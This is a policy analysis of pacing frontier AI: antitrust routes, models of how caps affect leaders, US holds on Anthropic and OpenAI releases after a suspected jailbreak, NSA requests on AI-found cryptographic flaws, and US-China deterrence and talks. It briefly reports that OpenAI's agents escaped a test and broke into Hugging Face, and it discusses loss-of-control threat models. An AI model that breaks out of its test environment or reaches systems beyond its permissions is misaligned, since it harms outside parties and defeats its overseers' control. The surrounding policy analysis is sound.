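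Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th)* lists the AI bill as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In the House, Representative Bob Latta proposed an amendment that would require notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as well as the Justice Department (House Rules Committee, 2026). No exemption had become law by the start of December.

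An antitrust exemption became politically harder to win after the companies called for a slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who sits on the Judiciary Committee, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning building a barrier to competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

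A company can seek agency review without a new law. It can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on whether the agency would challenge a planned agreement. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, but many welcomed such guidance. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

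But a favourable letter would not have prevented *Buist*, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Just Security also points out that reviews often take months, and by then the companies might have finished the model they wanted to delay. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained uncertain enough that Congress passed the 2015 law twenty months later. The limits Just Security describes are real, though its contributors helped to develop the 2026 bill and so have an interest in finding guidance insufficient.

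The safest legal route is for the government to impose the slowdown. If a law makes every developer wait, the companies have made no agreement that a subscriber can challenge. They may lobby for the law together, since courts generally protect joint appeals to government.

A bipartisan bill described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would require frontier developers to publish safety reports before deploying new models and to accept audits by licensed outside bodies, with fines of $1 million per violation. These rules might slow releases a little, but they would not set a pace for AI development. Setting one would require Congress to choose a limit, which could favour the leaders as much as a private agreement would.

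### Which limits keep the leaders ahead

The form of a limit strongly affects whether it protects the leaders. In an example with three invented companies, A scores 100 on some measure of capability, B scores 80 and C scores 40. Without a limit, each improves by 25% a year. The table gives their scores after five years.

| Rule | A | B | C | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
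| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No restraint | 305 | 244 | 122 | 61 | 183 |
| Freeze each company where it stands | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| One ceiling of 100 for everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Growth of at most 10% a year | 161 | 129 | 64 | 32 | 97 |

The freeze keeps every gap as it was. Under the common ceiling, B catches up with A after one year, and C does so after a little over four. The growth cap widens the gaps in points, but A remains two and a half times as capable as C. If the cap were instead ten points a year, the companies would reach 150, 130 and 90. The gaps would stay the same in points, but A would be only 1.7 times as capable as C.

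The height of the ceiling also matters. If it is 60 and companies may keep their existing models, C rises to 60 and stops there, 40 points behind A, while B stays 20 behind. MIRI's draft treaty would have this effect, since people could keep using existing models above its limits.

The 2023 open letter asked for a common ceiling at the level of GPT-4. Other companies could have caught up with OpenAI, but none could have overtaken it during the pause. Anthropic's waits between models are closer to a cap on the rate of growth. If every company adopted them, the leader would probably stay in front. A leader that accepted a ceiling at its own current level would give up more, because its competitors would soon be selling much the same product. That would be better evidence of good faith than an offer to slow everyone's growth.

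Whether a growth cap entrenches the leader also depends on what would have happened without the cap. If C could have grown by 50% a year by copying methods that A had to invent, it would have reached 304 after five years, almost level with A. Under the cap, it ends up 97 points behind. But if A's own AI speeds up its research, so that without the cap A would grow by 50% a year and C by 25%, A would reach 759, more than six times C's score, and the cap would protect C.

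There is some evidence for each possibility. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that openly available models lagged the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. This suggests that followers are catching up. But the gap in ability can grow even as the lag shrinks, if the leaders are improving faster than before. If they now improve twice as fast, a five-month lag covers as much progress as a ten-month lag did before.

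Companies or countries that expect a rule to keep them behind their rivals may not follow it for long. In 1922 the Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower limit, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

### Companies and countries outside the agreement

Frontier AI companies are the most likely to negotiate a joint slowdown, and they already meet without many of the developers it would affect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that shares safety information, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members.

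A safety standard that required developers to filter every request, or to be able to withdraw a model, would effectively ban publishing the weights of powerful models, which would remove a cheap alternative to the leaders' products. The standard might still be justified, because users can cheaply train the safeguards out of an open model. So even if a rule helps the leaders, that does not prove they wanted it for that reason.

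The same is true of measures against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a huge scale. Under one proposed defence, the leading companies would agree to release new models only to trusted partners at first. This could slow Chinese competitors, but it would also keep the models from start-ups and friendly countries that the leaders had not chosen.

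New entrants would do worst under a literal freeze, because a company with no model would not be allowed to build one. A cap on percentage growth has the same problem, because a company starting from zero could not grow at all. A single ceiling for all companies leaves room for newcomers, but the cost of complying may still keep them out. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 50% for one with sales of $10 million.

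Most poorer countries have no frontier developer, so a freeze would leave them dependent on foreign companies. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a similar division permanent in practice. It recognised the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, and the other members gave up the right to such weapons. In return they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. All five still have nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined it, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

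### Restraint without a fixed order

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that limits do not have to apply equally to every company. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the example of the three companies, a rule might stop progress only above a score of 90. A would stay at 100 while B and C rose to 90, which would cut A's lead over C from 60 to 10. This works as long as models below the threshold are safe. If better algorithms let a small company build something dangerous, an exemption based on revenue would still apply to that company.

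Catch-up rights go further by setting a looser limit for companies that are behind. If A could grow by 10% a year and C by 25%, C would reach 122 after five years, and A's lead would fall from 60 to 39. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly gave many developing countries an extra ten years to meet its limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An AI regulator would have to stop a leading company from gaining the looser limit by buying or controlling a smaller company.

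However, a restraint that brings the companies level may make the race more dangerous if it resumes. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, when abilities are public, halving the leader's lead also halves the most safety work it can do without falling behind. People who worry most about accidents therefore have some reason to tolerate a lead that people who worry about concentrated power would want to close.

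Sharing the benefits would leave the leaders ahead but give others part of the gain. The leaders could license their models cheaply, pay into a fund for poorer countries, or provide computing power to universities and start-ups. These measures would make up for lost income better than for lost influence. A country with cheap access would still depend on a foreign company, which may raise the price or end the access, so the country would need terms the company could not change alone.

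The most persuasive reply is that a slowdown could preserve competition by keeping the leader close enough for followers to catch up. If AI does more and more of the research, the company with the best AI may pull away for good in an unrestrained race, and could eventually become dominant enough to make lock-in possible. Critics often compare a slowdown with a market in which followers have a fair chance of catching up, but an unrestrained race may not continue to give them that chance.

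This does not justify every slowdown. OpenAI led in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026, so today's leader could still lose its place in open competition. A growth cap imposed too early would protect it from competitors. Regulators could reduce this danger by regularly checking whether the gaps between companies were widening, and loosening the limits on followers if they were.

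## US government holds in 2026: model releases and cryptography research

A government can hold back AI companies without any agreement between competitors, and the US government did so several times in 2026. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of a third. Later in the year, according to press reports, it asked both companies to stop research that might break the encryption protecting the internet. It published no conditions for ending any of these holds.

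### The two interventions in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter" about its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Such a letter imposes an export licence requirement on a single company without setting a rule for everyone else. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

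Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The operator of an online service cannot easily tell which users are foreign.

Export law usually covers transfers of technology, such as selling a machine abroad or showing its design to a foreign engineer. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the order stretched the law to cover merely using a model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky".

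The facts were unclear partly because the government never published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out. The Standing (2026), a website critical of the administration, reports that officials believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5 (get around its safeguards), but that the letter gave no details. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models also had.

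Export law was an odd tool for this problem. An American could use a dangerous jailbreak as easily as a foreigner could, but the order restricted only foreigners. It worked as a general safety measure only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups.

The department first let some trusted partners use the models again, then lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, officials had decided it was harmless, or officials had given in to complaints.

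While that hold was still in force, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would do so at first. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the company did not think such a process should "become the long-term default" but considered it the best way to reach a wider release. Because OpenAI yielded to pressure rather than a formal order, it had no legal decision to challenge.

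Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* attributes both interventions to fears about cyberattacks and calls them "improvised regulation". They also reversed the approach President Trump had taken earlier in June, when he signed an executive order providing for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), the order expressly did not create a licensing regime.

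Some critics suspected that the order against Anthropic was punishment. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI received only a request. But OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 widely, so the government didn't need an emergency order to delay it. If the department had published its reasons and what Anthropic had to fix, outsiders could have checked whether it treated the two companies alike.

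Anthropic did not object to government holds in principle. S&P Global reports the company's view that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

### The request about cryptography

Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, too hard to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so standards bodies have prepared "post-quantum" replacements based on different mathematics. In 2026, AI became a second reason to switch to these replacements.

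The companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

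On 3 December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and breaks foreign codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The NSA reportedly wanted any further work to go to a small team coordinating closely with it. The story relied on unnamed sources (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei later reported a similar request, also without naming sources, and could not establish whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

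OpenAI had imposed at least a partial halt. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He gave the instruction in mid-November, which fits the reported date of the NSA's request, but he may have acted on his own.

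The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the findings, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told the operators of sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum methods at once. The mixed message confused people. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts were advising businesses to switch quickly without panicking.

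In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their best models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause and argued that testing models for this ability before release gives defenders time to act.

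The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when people need time to fix a deployed system, but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and Goldwasser sees no reason to think mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

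### When secrecy buys time

Suppressing dangerous knowledge, one of the three means in the original definition, can involve keeping a result secret or not looking for it. The companies announced the first in their statement, while the NSA reportedly also wanted most of the research to stop.

Keeping a flaw secret is useful if people can repair it before someone else finds it. The table shows the chance that a rival finds the flaw before it is repaired, for different repair times and hypothetical monthly chances of discovery.

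| Chance of discovery each month | Repair takes 6 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 30% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 84% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 98% |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems in several years, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. If the monthly chance is 5%, cutting the repair time from 36 months to 6 lowers the total risk from 84% to 26%. If a research pause instead halved the monthly chance, because spies would have less new work to steal, the risk over a 36-month repair would still be about 60%. A pause is therefore a poor substitute for faster repair, although a government could try both.

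The risk of theft is the best argument for the pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security. A pause keeps the companies from producing new results that could leak, but it does not protect the results they already have.

A pause also hinders defenders. Everyone is being told to move to the post-quantum standards, and any serious flaw in them would be best found before the whole world has adopted them. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-assisted work on the mathematics behind some of these standards. Goldwasser considers the new attack no threat to today's systems, because it would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer. The small team in the NSA's reported request could do some of the work of looking for flaws, but many independent researchers would probably find more.

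Secrecy has worked in cryptography before. In 1974 IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers and designed a new US standard to resist it. They kept the method secret after talking to the NSA, and academics published it only around 1990. Few people then had the skills to rediscover it, and the standard included a defence against it from the start.

Conditions in 2026 were much less favourable. The flawed systems were already in use everywhere, and two companies had independently found weaknesses within months of each other. The September proposal on breakout time estimates that open models are perhaps six to eight months behind the best closed ones. If anyone with a good enough model can do the same mathematics, secrecy that began in summer 2026 may not last much beyond spring 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI could finish their own repairs around then, but hospitals, small businesses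 and poorer countries will probably take longer.

Efforts to keep a secret can also reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British and American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that their authors were working on a bomb. The NSA did not identify the affected systems in its December 2026 guidance, but it told operators which methods to remove. By the next day, outside experts were already publishing guesses about where the weaknesses lay (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

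The government had to accept some of this, because nobody can repair a system without knowing it needs repair. It ordered a faster move to post-quantum encryption in June but did not mention the AI discoveries until December. Those months of secrecy helped only the organisations that used them to prepare. Telling people what to replace, but not how to attack it, reveals less than publishing the result and still lets most people start work.

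Once people have replaced a flawed cipher, publishing the attack does little harm, although spies can then read old messages they recorded. Many other kinds of dangerous knowledge have no such fix. A simple recipe for a deadly pathogen would stay dangerous until there was a reliable defence, which might never exist. Suppressing it could mean monitoring research indefinitely, which brings risks of lock-in.

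### Is a hold conditional if nobody publishes the condition?

| Question | Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A suspected jailbreak | Fear of cyberattacks | Discoveries that the companies disclosed |
| Restrained activity | Use by foreigners and, in practice, by everyone | Release beyond vetted partners | Research outside a small team |
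| Enforcer | Commerce Department, under export law | The administration, by pressure | The NSA, by request |
| Release condition | None published; lifted after 18 days | None published | None published |
| Who bore the cost | Anthropic and its customers | OpenAI and customers who had to wait | Researchers, and anyone relying on flaws that stay unfound |

None of these holds had a stated release condition, so none was clearly conditional. Officials may have told the companies privately what they wanted, which would at least have given the companies a goal. But a private condition can change unnoticed, and the public can't tell whether a hold ended because the danger had passed or because a company lobbied successfully.

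There may be other cases. VandeHei reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, outsiders cannot count the holds or judge whether officials apply the same standard to each company.

Officials can fairly object that publishing a condition may reveal the danger. Announcing that a model will return once its developer has fixed a particular jailbreak would tell attackers what to try. But the government could publish the kind of evidence it needs, such as outside testers trying and failing to repeat the jailbreak, and give the details to a court or a congressional committee. It could also set an expiry date for the hold.

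Cryptography is the easier case because the government could tie the restriction to a stage in the repair, such as the point when banks, hospitals and other essential services have replaced the vulnerable methods. Anyone could follow progress towards it without learning how the attack works.

The heads of the three leading companies have all proposed more permanent arrangements. According to Axios, Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases, Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, and Altman wants a US-led international forum. Any of these bodies could set its tests before a dispute began, though the cost of certification could again favour large companies.

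### Who gains from a shared secret

The NSA gains the most obvious advantage. It wants American systems repaired, but until foreign governments repair theirs, a secret weakness could help it read their messages. These aims conflict when officials decide how much to disclose and how soon. No published evidence suggests that the agency delayed the warning for this reason, but its conflicting aims make it poorly suited to decide alone when secrecy should end.

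The companies that know the details can also protect themselves first. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed but could not share everything it knew. Briefing Cloudflare makes sense because its large network can protect many websites at once. But customers may then prefer briefed companies, and smaller competitors have to prepare for a threat that nobody will fully describe to them.

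The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that the joint statement did not make clear whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin, and that bitcoin's price rose by about 3% and then fell back the same day. An investor who knew whether bitcoin was affected could have made a lot of money.

The request to confine research to a small team would have increased this inequality. OpenAI and Anthropic would have lost some freedom but kept the findings and a close relationship with the agency, while academics could not have checked officials' claims about the size of the danger. Including a few independent cryptographers in the team and letting them report disagreements publicly in general terms would have reduced that problem without revealing the attack.

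## The United States and China: threats of sabotage, mutual restraint and talks

The US government can make an American company withdraw a model, but it can't make a Chinese company do so. To restrain a rival state, a government could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI projects. It could also promise not to attack them and concentrate on surviving accidents and misuse, or it could negotiate. Washington and Beijing began to negotiate in autumn 2026, but by early December neither had offered to slow down.

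### The threat of sabotage

Rival governments may not need a treaty if each can wreck the other's most dangerous projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

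Their argument starts with a government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and every country is in danger if it loses control. So the government has a reason to stop the project, whatever it thinks of the rival's intentions.

They worry most about AI research that runs without people, a form of recursive self-improvement. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if that made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. They think anyone who ran such research at full speed with existing safeguards would probably lose control.

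Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would voluntarily halt development when a model crosses a danger threshold, because armies want many of the capabilities that would trigger the halt and nobody could check for secret work. They also oppose a US government project to reach superintelligence first, since China could see it by satellite and would not wait for the outcome. They believe that MAIM already describes relations between the two countries, and that governments mainly need to recognise this and keep the standoff stable.

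They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from mild to severe:

1. spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them
4. physical attacks, such as missile strikes, on the same targets
5. threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

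### Would the threat work?

MAIM assumes that a state can see a rival's project and disable it, that the rival believes the state would do so, and that any retaliation would stay limited. The best-known objections come from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, one of whom summarises them in a later essay (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

Mazarr doubts that spies could report on a rival's progress reliably enough to justify starting a war. Suppose a truly dangerous project is under way in one year out of twenty. Spies notice it 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over a century there would be about 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false.

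Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI companies is easy. They write that one undiscovered flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most of them. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to admit inspectors. These could be AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules.

This answers the concern about access fairly well, but Mazarr also objects that there is no obvious moment to attack. METR's November assessment suggests that Anthropic's research is already partly automated. Even a spy who could read all of the company's internal data would struggle to identify the month when that automation became an emergency.

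The RAND researchers argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that disabling a project probably wouldn't require missiles, because hackers could corrupt a training run or damage a cooling system. Moving data centres underground would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take three to five times as long as normal construction, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

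Their own example of covert sabotage, the computer worm Stuxnet, suggests that sabotage is more likely to delay a project than to stop it. Stuxnet is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching. An attacker would also have to act before an AI model's training ended, because a finished model is much harder to destroy.

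The rival must also believe the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If the United States would not attack a poor country that had no bomb yet, its threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed one is hard to believe. Mazarr adds that a state may expect to reach superintelligence before anyone can attack it and to block attacks from then on, which would give it a reason to speed up. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that no government would sit by while its survival was at stake, an argument that is more convincing for covert hacking than for missile strikes.

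Mazarr's most serious objection is the risk of retaliation, because MAIM would commit both countries to starting a conflict under ambiguous conditions. The RAND researchers fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by having states explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and keep AI chips away from terrorists. States could also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972.

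Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, yet they recommend cyberattacks partly because these leave few signs. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a government might blame its rival for a software bug and retaliate, or mistake sabotage meant as a warning for a bug and carry on.

Doubts about the four assumptions compound. In an example with invented numbers, a state values winning the race at 100, an even balance at 50 and suffering sabotage at −30. It thinks its rival has an 80% chance of spotting the project in time, a 70% chance of being able to disable it and a 50% chance of being willing to. The overall chance of sabotage is 28%, which makes racing worth about 64. That is more than the 50 for an even balance, so the state races. If it put the rival's willingness at 90%, the chance of sabotage would be about 50%, racing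 would be worth about 34 and the state would hold back.

Mazarr also disputes the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and hit back, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. The outcomes are more alike than the mechanisms, since in both cases neither side dares to try for total dominance.

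### Mutual restraint

Mazarr suspects that MAIM addresses the wrong danger. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. He also expects its benefits to take years to turn into economic or military power, because people have to test discoveries and build factories. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country can subdue the other.

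He is more worried about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, an attack on the power grid or a model that causes harm on its own. He expected the first of these within months, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a fair example. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little against most of these dangers.

His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

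- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate on dangers that both fear, such as AI-made biological weapons.
- The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI, and on misuse and loss of control.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It makes society more resilient, with better cybersecurity, backup plans for essential services, and AI infrastructure that is hidden, spread out and well defended.

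Mazarr acknowledges that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Resilience is meant to make up for this, because a promise not to attack is easier to believe when an attack would achieve little. This is an advantage over MAIM, where restraint lasts only as long as each side feels threatened.

The proposal depends heavily on gradual progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled doesn't refute Mazarr, because progress can speed up and still come in steps, but the faster pace gives governments less time to adjust to each one. He accepts that a single decisive threshold, if one appeared, could change everything, and notes that leaders might act on a mistaken belief that one exists.

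Mazarr's plan would limit attacks on AI but would not limit AI development. If the main danger is a system that nobody can control, staying level with China means that both countries move towards building one at a similar pace. Resilience would help a city survive a hacked power grid, but it would probably help much less against a system more capable than the city's defenders.

Hiding and scattering data centres would also make a later halt harder to verify. The MIRI treaty requires every sizeable cluster to be in a declared location, and even MAIM works best when data centres are large, remote and easy to watch. A country that has spent several years making its AI hard to find would have trouble proving that it had stopped.

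### What Washington and Beijing agreed

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as saying afterwards that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

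The two texts differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese text used "AI Dialogue" and "in November". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the title doesn't mean the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

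Both texts refer to a "next" exchange because the first had already happened. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed AI during trade talks in New York shortly before the visit, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, Chinese officials might have mistaken the break-in for an American attack, and a quick message could have corrected the mistake. But a government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows about, and OpenAI took days to trace the real break-in to its own test.

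EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. A hotline also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency.

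China seems to have wanted a fairly specific agenda for the November talks. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. The account expected the two sides to discuss which risks count as major and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control, and to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that there had been too little time for this in September.

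Agreed definitions like these could later serve as trigger conditions. With a shared list of serious losses of control, both governments could at least recognise the same emergency, even if they had not yet agreed how to respond.

### Did the dialogue meet?

When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry told the reporter to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn). On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

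Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Five days after the meeting, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next session of the dialogue as due in November. By early December, neither government had publicly reported a separate session. Officials may have met privately, or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

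The scope of the military agreement is unclear. Bessent once described it as covering "any military decisions" made by AI, and another time as covering only major operations. Under the narrower version, an AI system could still choose individual targets once a person had approved the campaign. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In the Chinese state news agency's account, reproduced by Xiong (2026) in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi urges both countries to keep AI under human control, but the account includes no military pledge. Even the narrower version would be some progress beyond the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

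The two governments differ more in tone than in policy on the pace of AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

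Xi talks more about safety and wants the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. China's government has called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). But neither Xi nor the government offers in these remarks to slow Chinese development, and the country that is behind gives up little by coordinating. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange on testing and incidents, with no commitment to slow AI.

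Abiri suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a modest step towards common standards. Each government could enforce the same tests on its own companies without agreeing on how fast AI development as a whole should proceed.

### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

An agreement between two countries leaves out everyone else who bears the risk. The UN General Assembly, where leaders and campaigners called for restraint in September 2026, can recommend limits on AI but cannot impose them. The Security Council can impose limits, but the United States and China each have a veto, as the Soviet Union did when it blocked the Baruch Plan.

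Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the proposal on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

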